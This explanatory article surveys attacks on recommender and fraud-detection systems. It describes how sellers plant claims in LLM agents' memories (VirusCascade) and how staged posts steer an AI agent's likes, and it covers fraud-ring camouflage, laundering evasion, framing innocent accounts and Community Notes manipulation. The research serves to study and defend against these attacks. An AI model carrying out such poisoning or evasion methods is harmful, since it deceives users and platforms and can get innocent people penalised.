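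| Distance from the artificial user | Ordinary users | Adopted the claim | Adopted it in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two links (they had an item in common) | 12 | 33.6% | 0% |
| Four links | 25 | 25.8% | 0% |
| More than four links | 63 | 6.7% | 0% |

The effect weakened with distance but didn't stop. About 80 per cent of the users whose memories had picked up a distinctive phrase from the claims still had one in each of the next three rounds, although all the later activity was genuine.

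Popular items spread the claim more than other items do. A GNN would dilute the claim among a popular item's many honest customers. But a language model that rewrites a memory may keep a striking claim intact, no matter how many ordinary customers have bought the item since, and pass it to every later customer. Popular items could therefore be more dangerous in such systems than they would be under a GNN's message passing.

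An outsider can't write directly into a user's memory, so Hao and colleagues also built VirusCascade, an attack that uses only what a seller controls. It rewrites the promoted product's description to include qualities that make popular products appealing, such as comfort or durability. False users then move from popular products to the promoted one in plausible steps. There were five false users for every 100 genuine ones, and each made at most six interactions.

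VirusCascade put the promoted item in the top 20 for 38.4 per cent of genuine users, averaged over three recommenders and two sets of products. The best rival attack in each setting averaged 19.9 per cent. However, the agents ranked only 100 candidates at a time, so an item in a random position would make the top 20 for 20 per cent of users. The best rivals therefore did no better than chance, and VirusCascade reached about twice that rate. The promoted items were unpopular and probably started well below chance, so the true improvement may be larger.

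Attacks that added only false interactions rarely got the item into the top ten for more than 3 per cent of users, so a convincing description seems to matter a lot. In a real shop, the product would first have to become one of the 100 candidates, and one of the datasets that Hao and colleagues drew on has over 73,000 products. Their main test doesn't show whether the attack would help at that earlier stage.

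More connections don't always make such a system more vulnerable. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied how many items each user dealt with at a time and how many users there were per item. They gave a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents false instructions or memories, then counted how many of the other agents picked up the planted material.

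Contamination grew quickly and then levelled off. When the same users shared fewer items, contamination spread faster among the items, probably because each item reached more users. There was no such pattern among users, and some more connected arrangements had less contamination than less connected ones. Hu and colleagues expected lower rates than earlier work had found for other kinds of agents, because a rewritten memory can lose part of what the attacker planted. In Hao and colleagues' test, rewriting mostly preserved the claim, so whether a claim persists probably depends on its wording and on the instructions agents receive for updating their memories.

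Both teams simulated about 100 users, and neither tested a live service. In Hu and colleagues' simulation, the attackers controlled a quarter of the system, which hardly any outsider could achieve. Hu and colleagues also measured the contents of the agents' memories, which don't necessarily affect what the agents recommend. They used a language model to classify each memory as contaminated or not, and spot-checked the results but hadn't fully compared them with human judgements.

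### When an agent's own likes do the work

An attacker may not need any false engagement if the user is itself an AI agent, such as one that runs somebody's social media account. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied a simulated feed that scores each post as

similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five posts the user liked)

The attacker publishes posts in five stages. The earliest closely match the user's profile, and each later stage moves a little further from it. Once the agent likes posts from one stage, the recommender scores posts from the next stage higher because they resemble the ones just liked. The recommender uses text similarity rather than a graph, but the stages have the same function as a path of links.

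Suppose the agent's last five likes were all the attacker's posts. An ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.64 to those likes, so it scores 0.80 × 1.64, or 1.31. The attacker's next post has a similarity of 0.75 to the profile and 0.95 to the likes, so it scores 0.75 × 1.95, or 1.46, and ranks higher. The attacker can't continue like this indefinitely. If s is the profile similarity of the last ordinary post to make the shortlist, the proof requires the attacker's posts to stay above s/(2 − s²). With s at 0.80, the limit is about 0.59.

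Xing and colleagues mixed 200 such posts with 2,000 ordinary ones and tested 50 user profiles. Final-stage posts first filled half the feed after an average of about 180 to 250 of the 400 rounds, depending on the language model that ran the agent. Between 48 and 68 of the attacker's posts got onto the shortlist although their similarity to the profile was too low to put them there.

The gradual approach mattered less than the theory suggests. When the attacker published only the final-stage posts, 40 of the 50 users still saw at least one of them, because the agents had liked similar ordinary posts. The simulation left out other users' activity and the age of posts, both of which could push the attacker's posts down a real feed. The simulation shows that a recommender can amplify an agent's bad choice, but not how often this would happen on a real platform.

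### False engagement on live platforms

False engagement is easy to buy on live social media platforms. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies information operations, bought it on seven of them, and more than 30,000 false accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts that the researchers identified, the highest rate in the series of tests so far, but manipulation remained cheap. These figures don't measure how much false engagement changes what other people see.

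A case from the 2026 American midterm elections has the same gap. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a 16 October Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts on X about celebrities and Democratic candidates. Researchers linked the posts to a Russian operation known as Matryoshka.

Bloomberg examined 130 videos and fake newspaper pages published between 10 September and 9 October. Some posts gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour, after which the views abruptly stopped rising, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*, a summary of the findings. One video had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. Another had 50,839 views within 20 minutes and a single repost. Deschide.md's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*, another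 summary, mentions a video with 35,000 views from an account with 35 followers.

These figures are good evidence of false views, but they don't show that X recommended the posts to more people. A view count covers a single post, so the bots could link that post to a new audience only if they also used other posts that genuine people liked. X's ranking might still have treated a high count as a sign of popularity, but then genuine views, likes and reposts should have followed the burst. The views stopped abruptly, which suggests that few followed, and Deschide.md reports that most of the fakes failed to spread widely.

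X could also have caused the stop by limiting the posts or suspending the accounts. It eventually suspended 80 per cent of the accounts that Bloomberg had linked to the campaign, and removed ten more after Bloomberg contacted it, UA.News reports. To find out whether the false views affected recommendations, researchers would have to compare how often X showed genuine users similar posts with and without false views. X could do this from its own records, but outsiders who see only the public counters can't.

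The view count could also have influenced people directly, because a video with 155,300 views looks more important than one with 20. The bots would have caused this effect through people's judgement, not through the recommender.

A few days later, a separate Russian operation, Storm-1516, reached a large audience by another method. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two false videos about a Senate candidate that a new account with few followers posted on X. Fifteen suspected bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos again. One of the videos had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours.

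The bots may have helped the post spread, but most of those views could have come from the large accounts' own followers. The total doesn't show how many views came from followers who saw the video in the ordinary way, from people to whom X recommended it, or from bots.

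## How fraud rings hide in the graphs used to find them

Fifteen accounts that all share the same post within minutes look suspicious as a group, even if each looks ordinary by itself. Fraud detectors use graphs to find such groups. Someone who runs 50 fake accounts rarely has 50 phones, bank cards and addresses, so some of the accounts share them, and every shared phone or card links supposedly unrelated accounts. Similarly, paid reviewers keep reviewing the same shops, and a ring's false insurance claims may all involve the same doctor.

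A ring can avoid these links by buying more phones and cards, but this is expensive. It is often cheaper to keep the revealing links and add ordinary ones, such as purchases from reputable shops. Links or behaviour that a fraudulent account adds to look legitimate are called camouflage.

### Outnumbering the revealing links

In the averaging detector from the earlier example, attacker accounts start at −1 and honest ones at 1, so an account linked only to five partners in its ring still averages −1 after one round. If it adds links to 15 honest accounts, the average rises to (15 − 6)/21, or 0.43, and the account looks mostly honest. This camouflage breaks homophily, because most of the account's neighbours are unlike it. Honest accounts are also easy to find. In one insurer's data, only about 1 per cent of claims were fraudulent, so even links chosen at random would nearly all lead to honest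 claims.

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) describes several detectors built to deal with this. CARE-GNN compares an account with each neighbour and uses reinforcement learning to choose which neighbours' data to use. PC-GNN selects neighbours with a learned measure of distance and balances the fraudulent and honest examples it trains on. GAGA sorts neighbours into groups, partly by their known labels, and summarises each group separately. Newly added accounts have no label, so they can't dilute the data from known fraudsters.

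In the example above, a detector that kept only the five most similar neighbours would probably keep the five partners, and the average would return to −1. But if the account has also copied the profile and habits of honest users, it may resemble them more than it resembles its partners, and the filter could then discard the partners and keep the honest neighbours.

### How much a dense ring can hide

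Another approach is to measure something that camouflage can't change. FRAUDAR, which Hooi and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a detector of this type. It looks for groups with unusually many links among their own members. For reviewers and shops, the basic procedure is as follows:

1. Start with every reviewer and shop, and divide the number of reviews by the number of reviewers and shops. The result is the group's density.
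2. Remove the reviewer or shop with the fewest remaining reviews, and calculate the density again.
3. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Report the group that had the highest density along the way.

Suppose ten shops pay for reviews, and 50 fake accounts each review all ten. This gives 500 reviews among 60 members (the accounts and the shops), a density of 8.3 reviews per member. Each account then reviews 40 honest shops as camouflage, so only a fifth of its reviews are for the shops that paid. The ring's density is still 8.3, because it is calculated by counting only reviews between members.

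The procedure always finds a group at least half as dense as the densest one in the graph. If the highest density is d, every member of the densest group has at least d links inside it, since removing a member with fewer would raise the density. When the procedure is about to remove the first of these members, the whole group is still there, so that member has at least d links. The procedure always removes whoever has the fewest links, so everyone else left also has at least d. Each link is shared by two members, so the density at that point is at least d/2.

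This limits how much fraud can hide. Suppose every group without a false account has a density of at most 3. If a ring's density is above 6, the procedure must report a group with a density above 3, which must contain at least one false account. The ring in the example exceeds this limit, and more camouflage wouldn't change that. To stay within it, the ring would have to cut its 500 paid reviews to 360 or spread them over 74 accounts instead of 50.

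The limit therefore applies to the number of paid reviews per account, and an attacker with enough accounts can still post as many as he likes. It also depends on honest users not forming very dense groups themselves. If a few dozen enthusiasts review every restaurant in a small town, their group may be denser than the ring. A detector can reduce this problem by giving less weight to reviews of popular places, but honest groups around obscure ones would remain. Even when a ring exceeds the limit, the procedure guarantees only that the reported group contains at least one false account, so investigators would have to trace the others from that one.

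### Gangs that add new nodes

Choi and colleagues tested how well CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA withstand a gang that adds nodes to protect its existing ones. They used three graphs of real fraud, in which the nodes are articles, reviews or claims rather than people.

| Graph | Nodes | Fraudulent nodes | What counts as a gang | Average budget per gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 16,488 news articles | 3,898 | False articles shared by the same user | 52 nodes, 2,356 links |
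| YelpChi | 45,900 reviews | 6,656 | False reviews by one user, or of one product in one month | 25 nodes, 2,120 links |
| LifeIns | 122,792 insurance claims | 1,264 | Fraudulent claims grouped with the insurer's help | 19 nodes, 130 links |

The gangs in the test data averaged about 12, 5 and 6 members, so the attacker can add several new nodes for each member he wants to protect. He can see the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, so he uses a surrogate model, a graph convolutional network, to plan the attack. He adds the nodes after the detector is trained, which makes this an evasion attack.

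The MonTi attack first selects up to 128 nodes within two links of the gang. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then processes these nodes, the gang and the planned new nodes together. It produces the new nodes' features and a score for every link they could have. MonTi gives each new node one link to a gang member, then adds the highest-scoring remaining links until it reaches the link budget. New nodes can therefore have different numbers of links, whereas earlier methods gave them all the same number. They can also link to each other. This is a direct attack because every new node links to a target.

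The table shows the percentage of gang members that each detector classified as legitimate. G-NIA, TDGIA, Cluster Attack and G²A2C are earlier injection attacks with the same budget. A dash means the attack ran out of memory or didn't finish within five days.

| Graph and detector | No attack | G-NIA | TDGIA | Cluster Attack | G²A2C | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 60.7 | 55.2 | 57.1 | – | 88.4 |
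| GossipCop-S, PC-GNN | 55.6 | 66.3 | 60.7 | 61.8 | – | 89.4 |
| GossipCop-S, GAGA | 21.7 | 25.8 | 24.6 | 22.1 | – | 41.3 |
| YelpChi, CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 34.8 | 30.1 | 30.0 | – | 55.6 |
| YelpChi, PC-GNN | 59.1 | 63.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | – | 94.2 |
| YelpChi, GAGA | 28.0 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 28.0 | – | 29.6 |
| LifeIns, CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 15.9 | 18.3 | – | 17.2 | 18.6 |
| LifeIns, PC-GNN | 16.2 | 16.3 | 18.3 | – | 20.1 | 19.8 |
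| LifeIns, GAGA | 15.7 | 17.1 | 23.4 | – | – | 27.3 |

MonTi did the most damage in eight of the nine cases, but the size of the effect varied widely. After the attack, PC-GNN missed nearly every gang member on two of the graphs, though it had already missed more than half before it. GAGA hardly changed on YelpChi. On the insurance claims, none of the detectors built for camouflage lost more than 12 percentage points. An ordinary graph convolutional network did much worse on the same claims. The share it missed rose from 28 to over 99 per cent when the surrogate had the same design, so the detectors built for camouflage gave real protection there.

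Choi and colleagues also tested MonTi on two standard research graphs, using an ordinary graph convolutional network instead of a fraud detector. Each attack had a single target and added one node and one link. On a graph of Amazon products, MonTi raised the error rate from 20 to 96 per cent, while G-NIA raised it to 95. On the PubMed citation graph, MonTi raised it from 24 to 85 per cent, while G²A2C raised it to 82. MonTi's lead was small in these tests, which had no gang to coordinate.

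Large gangs seemed to benefit most. On GossipCop-S, the share that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48 to 59 per cent when a gang and its direct neighbours numbered ten or fewer, and from 55 to 99 per cent when they numbered more than 1,000. But the budget also grew with this number. Under the paper's formula, the smallest gangs could add one node each and the largest at least 50, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of budget. In a separate test, larger budgets raised the error rate sharply at first and then made little difference.

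An attacker would have trouble adding some of these nodes. On GossipCop-S, two articles are linked only if several users shared both, so each new link requires several accounts to share the same two articles. On YelpChi, a new review is automatically linked to other reviews of the same product from the same month, and the attacker can't choose among them. MonTi also sets the new nodes' features as numbers, which may not match any real text, as Lei and colleagues found with citation graphs. When the new nodes on GossipCop-S instead copied the features of real articles, CARE-GNN still missed 78 per cent of gang members. GAGA missed only 26 per cent, compared with 22 per cent without an attack and 44 per cent when the nodes had MonTi's own features. Much of the danger to GAGA may therefore come from features that no real article has.

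The attack barely changed the overall error rate for other nodes, so an operator who monitored only that rate wouldn't notice it. The rate is an average over thousands of nodes, however, so a few changes close to the gang might not show up in it.

### Comparing an account with its surroundings

A detector can also check whether an account's data fit its neighbours' data. *Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026) trains a model only on accounts presumed to be legitimate. The model learns how an account's features usually relate to the average features of its neighbours. It then measures how much the neighbours help to explain a new account, and flags the account if they help too little. The threshold is set to flag about 5 per cent of legitimate accounts.

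Researchers tested a detector against four simulated disguises on a graph of 153,000 Ethereum wallets, some used for phishing, and one of 11,000 Reddit users, some of them banned. The detector caught 100 per cent of the Ethereum accounts and 98 per cent of the Reddit accounts that copied legitimate features but had random neighbours. It also caught every Reddit account that linked itself to 50 decoys. It was least effective against accounts that linked to the ten best-connected legitimate ones, catching 97 per cent on Ethereum and 88 per cent on Reddit.

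The high rates for random surroundings are probably too favourable, because Bayram and Cordy simulated those surroundings with random numbers rather than data from real accounts. In another test, they gradually made an account's surroundings more convincing, and detection fell below 50 per cent once the convincing part made up roughly 56 to 58 per cent. The detector was also more vulnerable when 10 per cent of the supposedly legitimate training accounts were fraudulent, and on Ethereum it then caught only 39 per cent of the accounts with links to well-connected wallets.

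Links to honest accounts don't affect the density limit, but they can defeat this detector. On a payment network, a fraud ring can create these links without anyone's consent.

### Redirecting laundered money

In money laundering, the links are the crime, because each one is a payment that moves illicit funds. A launderer can't simply hide them among honest links, but he may be able to send the money by another route. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, using detectors that classify payments rather than accounts and treat every payment as a separate link, even when two accounts pay each other many times.

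All the payment data are simulated and come from a public IBM benchmark. The two versions in the main test contain 5.1 and 6.9 million payments, of which about 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, respectively, are illicit. Simulation provides a correct label for every payment, which no bank has, but real launderers may behave differently from simulated ones.

The attacker knows the model's design and parameters, the whole graph and every label. He can redirect an illicit payment, but only to another criminal account. He can't change the payment's sender, amount or time, and he can't alter honest payments. The attack adapts Geisler and colleagues' method to payments by adding a score for every possible recipient. It keeps the most damaging of 50 altered graphs.

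Heijmans and colleagues measured detection by PR-AUC, which combines, over every possible threshold, the share of flagged payments that are illicit and the share of illicit payments that the detector flags. PR-AUC fell by up to a fifth of its original value when the attacker redirected half of the illicit payments, and by less than 5 per cent when he redirected 5 per cent of them or fewer. In the version with more crime, 5 per cent of the illicit payments is about 80 out of 1,611.

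Redirecting the same number of payments at random did much less harm, so the choice of payments and recipients matters. The result also depends on the model and the data. For a second detector, redirecting half of the illicit payments reduced PR-AUC by about 3 per cent on one version of the data and 24 per cent on the other.

In some respects, the attacker probably has more control than any real launderer. His pool of recipients contains every account that ever sends or receives an illicit payment, over 5,000 in each version, as if all the criminals belonged to one organisation. Later payments also stay in place, even if the accounts making them no longer receive the money to fund them. But unlike a real launderer, he can't split a payment into smaller ones, delay it or add harmless payments as camouflage.

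When the attacker could redirect 10 per cent of all payments to any account, rather than only criminals' own payments, PR-AUC fell much further, by 39 to 70 per cent. Random redirection alone reduced it by 19 to 64 per cent. Heijmans and colleagues consider an attacker with this much control implausible, because nobody can redirect payments between strangers. The comparison suggests that studies with unrestricted attackers may greatly exaggerate the danger to banks.

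The researchers also tested how well a model recognises specific laundering patterns in a smaller artificial graph. One pattern is a cycle, in which money passes through several accounts and returns to where it started. After the attack redirected 10 per cent of the payments, PR-AUC for cycles of five and six accounts fell from nearly perfect to below 60 per cent. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, because the researchers scored the model against the original graph's labels, and redirecting a single payment can break a cycle.

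On the IBM data, training the detector on attacked graphs recovered much of the lost performance. A detector trained with 20 per cent of illicit payments redirected lost about as much PR-AUC to the full attack as the original had lost to random redirection. This held when the attacker redirected half of the illicit payments. The training changed performance without an attack by at most 1.3 percentage points.

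### What Tencent's test can show

*Grad*, the WeChat Pay work mentioned earlier, describes users who build up a normal payment history and commit fraud only occasionally. On the team's measure, fraudsters on WeChat Pay were 83.2 per cent similar to honest users, compared with 41.8 per cent in a public Amazon dataset that researchers often use to test fraud detectors. If the measure is fair, a detector that works on the Amazon data may find few differences between fraudsters and honest users at WeChat Pay.

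The Grad detector generates new links between users instead of filtering a fraudster's existing ones. It first shuffles all the users into random groups of 32, which separates fraudsters from the neighbours they chose. It then generates links within each group, guided by a model trained on labelled examples to tell fraudsters from honest users. The new links tend to join users who seem alike, which restores some of the homophily that camouflage destroyed. The detector uses these links together with the original ones.

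Tencent compared Grad online with two graph models it already ran. The table gives the results as percentages. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random fraudster above a random honest user, and average precision is similar to PR-AUC.

| Model | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model 1 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Existing model 2 | 80.3 | 78.8 |
| Grad | 93.3 | 88.0 |

These gains are large, and unlike all the simulations, the test involved real fraudsters who had a financial reason to disguise themselves. The test is good evidence that a new design can find disguised fraud that older models miss. But *Grad* doesn't report how long the test lasted, how many users it covered or how much the results varied, so readers can't judge how reliable the gains are.

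The sample also can't have been typical of the platform's users. The first existing model's average precision is higher than its AUC, which is possible only if more than about 5 per cent of the users in the test were fraudsters. In the team's offline data, 0.33 per cent of users were. When fraud is that rare, even a good model can flag more honest users than fraudsters, and the online results don't show how often this would happen.

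It is also unclear how Tencent knew which users were fraudsters. On the live system, blacklists and fixed rules block some users before the model scores them, and experts then check the users it ranks as high-risk. If the labels for the test came from these checks, they would leave out fraudsters whom every model ranked as safe. The test could then show that Grad beat the older models on known fraud, but not how much fraud Grad missed.

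An outside team would need Tencent's private records to repeat the test. More importantly, the fraudsters had adapted to the older models but had not yet encountered Grad, so its lead may shrink as they learn which accounts it blocks. Measuring any drop would require results from months after the launch.

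## Making innocent accounts look guilty

When a fraud ring links its accounts to honest ones as camouflage, each of those honest accounts gains a fraudulent neighbour, which may harm it as a side effect. Other attackers intend this harm. In framing by association, an attacker attaches links or signals to a legitimate target so that a platform demotes, flags or suspends it. In the earlier worked example, three false accounts got T flagged this way.

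In framing, the attacker tries to make innocent accounts look guilty, whereas in evading detection he tries to make his own accounts look honest. Framing can still be an evasion or a poisoning attack in the technical sense, because those terms refer only to when the attacker changes the data.

Framing an account also differs from an ordinary false alarm, which needs no attacker. If Tara buys a second-hand phone from a man whose accounts a shop has banned, the shop's detector may flag her although nobody meant to harm her. The detector might have the same data if an attacker had framed her. But an operator can estimate the rate of ordinary false alarms from past mistakes and adjust the threshold, whereas an attacker picks the victim and the moment, and can start again after the operator clears the account.

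### What the target can see, refuse or undo

An attacker can frame a target by several routes, and they leave the target with different options.

| What others attach to the target | Can the target see it? | Can the target refuse it? | Can the target undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, mutes and reports | Rarely | No | No |
| Spam links to its website | Mostly, with some work | No | Only by asking the linking sites to remove them or the search engine to ignore them |
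| Purchased followers | Yes | Only if the account approves its followers | Yes, but often one at a time |
| False reviews of its products | Yes, but not who paid for them | No | Only the shop can delete them |
| A device, card or address shared with a banned account | Rarely | Rarely | Hardly ever |

When a search engine penalises websites for receiving bought links, it gives their rivals a way to frame them. Under PageRank alone, an extra incoming link normally helps a page, so a rival would gain nothing by adding one. Site owners therefore began to buy links, and a search engine can respond by ignoring those links or by penalising the sites that receive them. If it penalises the sites, anyone can try to get a competitor punished by buying a thousand spam links to its site. Ignoring the links prevents this kind of framing, but then an owner who buys links for his own site risks only the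 money he spends on them. Google has let site owners submit a list of links for it to disregard, which helps owners who know about the links and have time to go through them.

Followers and reviews raise the same problem. Fake engagement is cheap, and the seller of 5,000 fake followers doesn't check whether the buyer owns the account that will receive them. A shop that finds 50 paid five-star reviews on a kettle can't tell from the reviews who bought them. The kettle's maker is the obvious suspect, so a competitor might pay for the reviews to make the maker look guilty.

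Targets have the least control over links made through shared identifiers. Families share tablets, students share an internet connection, and an accountant may log in to the accounts of a dozen sellers. Suppose a shop bans Boris and then suspends Anna's seller account because both once used the same connection. Anna may never have heard of Boris, and she can't delete the shop's record of the connection. The shop may also refuse to tell her which identifier linked them, because real fraudsters would then know what to change. Outsiders also struggle to study such suspensions, because only the shop knows whether a shared connection, a customer's complaint or both led to the decision.

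Accidents probably cause many of these links, but some are easy to create on purpose. An attacker can type somebody else's postal address into an account he expects to lose. Linking his account to the target's phone or bank card is much harder, because he needs access to it. An identifier the platform has verified is therefore better evidence than one a user merely entered.

### The vulnerability record on Twitter's ranking code

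Blocks and reports became a formal security issue in 2023, after Twitter (now X) published part of its recommendation code. A day later, a developer complained on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that it allowed "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse", according to CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds* (2023). Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* (2023) identifies the developer as Federico Andres Lois.

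On 3 April, MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the public catalogue of software flaws, gave the issue an identifier. *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) describes a "denial of service (reduction of reputation score)" that attackers cause by arranging for several accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report a target. The entry also claims that attackers exploited the flaw "in the wild in March and April 2023".

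There is little evidence for that last claim. The entry doesn't name a victim or give the size of any fall in a score, and it cites only the GitHub complaint, the code, a blog post and three tweets. Nobody outside MITRE knows who submitted the flaw to the catalogue. CyberScoop reports that a Twitter user made a similar claim on the day of the complaint, that "botnet/activist armies" were crushing accounts this way. Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, replied by asking who was behind the botnets and offering a million-dollar bounty "if convicted".

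In February 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to MITRE's entry and rated exploitation as "none", meaning it had found no evidence of active attacks and no public demonstration of an attack. Attacks may still have happened, since only Twitter could see who had blocked whom and how the scores had changed.

On 2 June 2023, MITRE marked the entry as disputed by Twitter. The change log in the US government's copy, NVD's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), shows the added note, in which Twitter calls the effect of such signals on its ranking "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". Twitter thus accepted that blocks, mutes and reports affected ranking and objected only to calling this a flaw. The note doesn't address accounts coordinating these signals, which was the point of the complaint.

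Government analysts rated the flaw in NVD before the dispute. Their rating assumes an attack that is easy to carry out over the internet, needs no special access and has a high impact on availability, meaning whether people can use a service. This probably exaggerates the danger, because an attacker needs many accounts that can block and report, and a lower score reduces a person's audience without shutting the person out. CISA later rated the technical impact as only partial.

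### What X's newer code does with a block

X has since replaced the ranking system. A copy of the notes that X (2026) released with its code in May describes a model that predicts, for each viewer and post, how likely the viewer is to take each of 15 actions. The post's score is

score = sum of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The notes don't mention an account reputation score like the one in the vulnerability record.

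X added the weights in an August release. Social Media Today lists them from a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, gives the values after an early December release. His figures are unofficial, but they closely match the earlier ones except for the weights for likes and "not interested".

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in early December 2026 |
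|---|---|---|
| Report | −234 | −234 |
| Mute | −59 | −58.8 |
| Not interested | −43 | −55.72 |
| Block | −31 | −31.2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |

These weights multiply predicted probabilities, so ten reports don't subtract 2,340 points from a post's score. Reports matter when they change what the model predicts for other people. With the August weights, raising the predicted chance of a report by 0.2 percentage points lowers a post's score by 0.47 points, almost as much as a like predicted with certainty would add. An attacker who could produce even that small a rise among ordinary viewers would do serious damage.

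It is unclear whether an attacker could use false accounts to reduce Tara's reach. Social Media Today says that the penalties apply only to the viewer concerned and don't affect a post's wider reach, but the same article warns that accounts which attract reports and blocks will lose a lot of reach. A block hides Tara's posts from the account that made it, which doesn't help an attacker whose accounts are all false. However, blocks and reports could affect genuine viewers through training. If the model learns from records in which hundreds of accounts reported Tara, it may predict reports from other people who see her posts, especially people whose activity resembles that of the false accounts. X would then have moved the weakness from a visible score into the model's parameters, where it is harder to find.

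The public code can't settle this, because the answer depends on the data X trains on and how it filters them. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported a similar complaint about the January release: researchers thought they could learn little from it about how X works. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the August release was 10 to 15 times larger but still left out the systems that use X's AI model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said it kept those systems private so that spammers couldn't use them.

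In August, X began piloting a page where users can check for labels that limit the visibility of their accounts or posts, according to Kumari. The pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the previous month. Targets in the pilot can now learn that X has restricted their account or a post, which Lois could not have found out in 2023, but they still can't tell from the label whose reports, if any, led to it.

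### How many raters it takes to bury a note

An attacker can also turn a crowd's judgement against accurate information. On X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The raters and notes form a graph in which each rating is an edge, and a note's writer can't refuse a rating.

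Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how many hostile raters the system can withstand. X's algorithm assumes that the rating rater u gives note n is roughly

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The symbol μ stands for how generous raters are overall, i_u for how generous this rater is, and i_n for how helpful the note is. The last term captures political bias. If the rater and the note lean the same way, f_u and f_n have the same sign, which raises the expected rating. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. The basic rule for publishing a note requires i_n to be above 0.4 and f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

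A rough calculation suggests that 18 hostile ratings out of 100 could keep X from publishing a note. The simulation sets μ at 0.17 and the average rater's generosity at 0.25. Ignoring bias, if all 100 raters call a note helpful, its helpfulness is 1 − 0.17 − 0.25, or 0.58, and X publishes it. If 18 of them call it unhelpful instead, the average rating drops to 0.82 and the note's helpfulness to 0.40, which is too low. The real algorithm also adjusts its estimate of each rater, so the number of hostile ratings needed will differ.

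Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated datasets, each with 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings. They matched the mix of ratings, and the number per rater and per note, to X's real data. When hostile raters marked down every note they thought helpful, they didn't need to coordinate to break the system. Once they made up about 12 per cent of raters, X's code published only unhelpful notes.

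Coordinated raters marked down only the helpful notes that leaned one way. They began to have an effect when they made up about 5 per cent of raters, and at about 20 per cent they suppressed every helpful note on the targeted side. Notes on the other side were unaffected. The share needed to suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes ranged from 5 to 19 per cent, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from one side.

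X's code filters out raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. This worked when there were few hostile raters, but once there were enough to change the decisions, their ratings matched and the filter kept them. Rating most notes honestly may also help coordinated raters stay above two thirds. With the simulation's settings, roughly 38 per cent of notes are helpful enough to publish and about half of those lean the targeted way, so a coordinated rater rates about four notes in five honestly.

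These percentages don't translate directly into numbers of accounts. X's data had about 1.15 million raters, so 20 per cent would be 230,000. But the average note had only about 71 ratings, and 20 per cent of that is 14. The experiment scattered its simulated attackers at random over a whole side's notes and didn't test a small group concentrating on one note. Such a group might need far fewer accounts, although each would first have to build a record of ratings that the system accepts.

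The study shows a weakness in the algorithm, not an actual attack. Its simulated raters follow the algorithm's own assumptions, including a single left-to-right scale of bias, more neatly than real people do. The system has also changed since the June 2025 code used in the study. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The simulated attack works through the people who rate notes rather than those who write them, but if a few bots now write half the notes, the real mix of notes may no longer resemble the simulated one.

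A note's author would struggle to recognise an attack, because the code failed to publish 30 to 40 per cent of helpful notes even with no hostile raters and no polarisation. Outsiders have a better chance of detecting this kind of attack than one that uses blocks and reports, because X publishes the ratings. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, a drop that someone monitoring the system could notice. Truong and colleagues warn that such monitoring requires an independent way to tell which side a note is on, because the algorithm's estimates of bias can be inaccurate.

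### Whether an unchosen link can justify a penalty

The case against penalising people for such links can be set out as an argument:

1. A platform should penalise someone only for what they did, or on good evidence that they did it.
2. A link that other people created without someone's consent is not something that person did.
3. Such a link is also poor evidence of what the person did, because an attacker can attach it to anyone.
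4. A platform should therefore not penalise someone on the basis of such links alone.

Platforms can object that ranking isn't punishment. Nobody has a right to appear in a stranger's feed, and it makes sense to show an account to fewer people if they are likely to block it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* similarly defends the high weight of negative feedback in the 2023 formula because it lets people improve their own feeds by teaching the system what they don't want. This is a good reason for Anna's block to change what she sees, but a weaker reason for it to change what Boris sees, and no reason to suspend the account of a seller who lives on the income.

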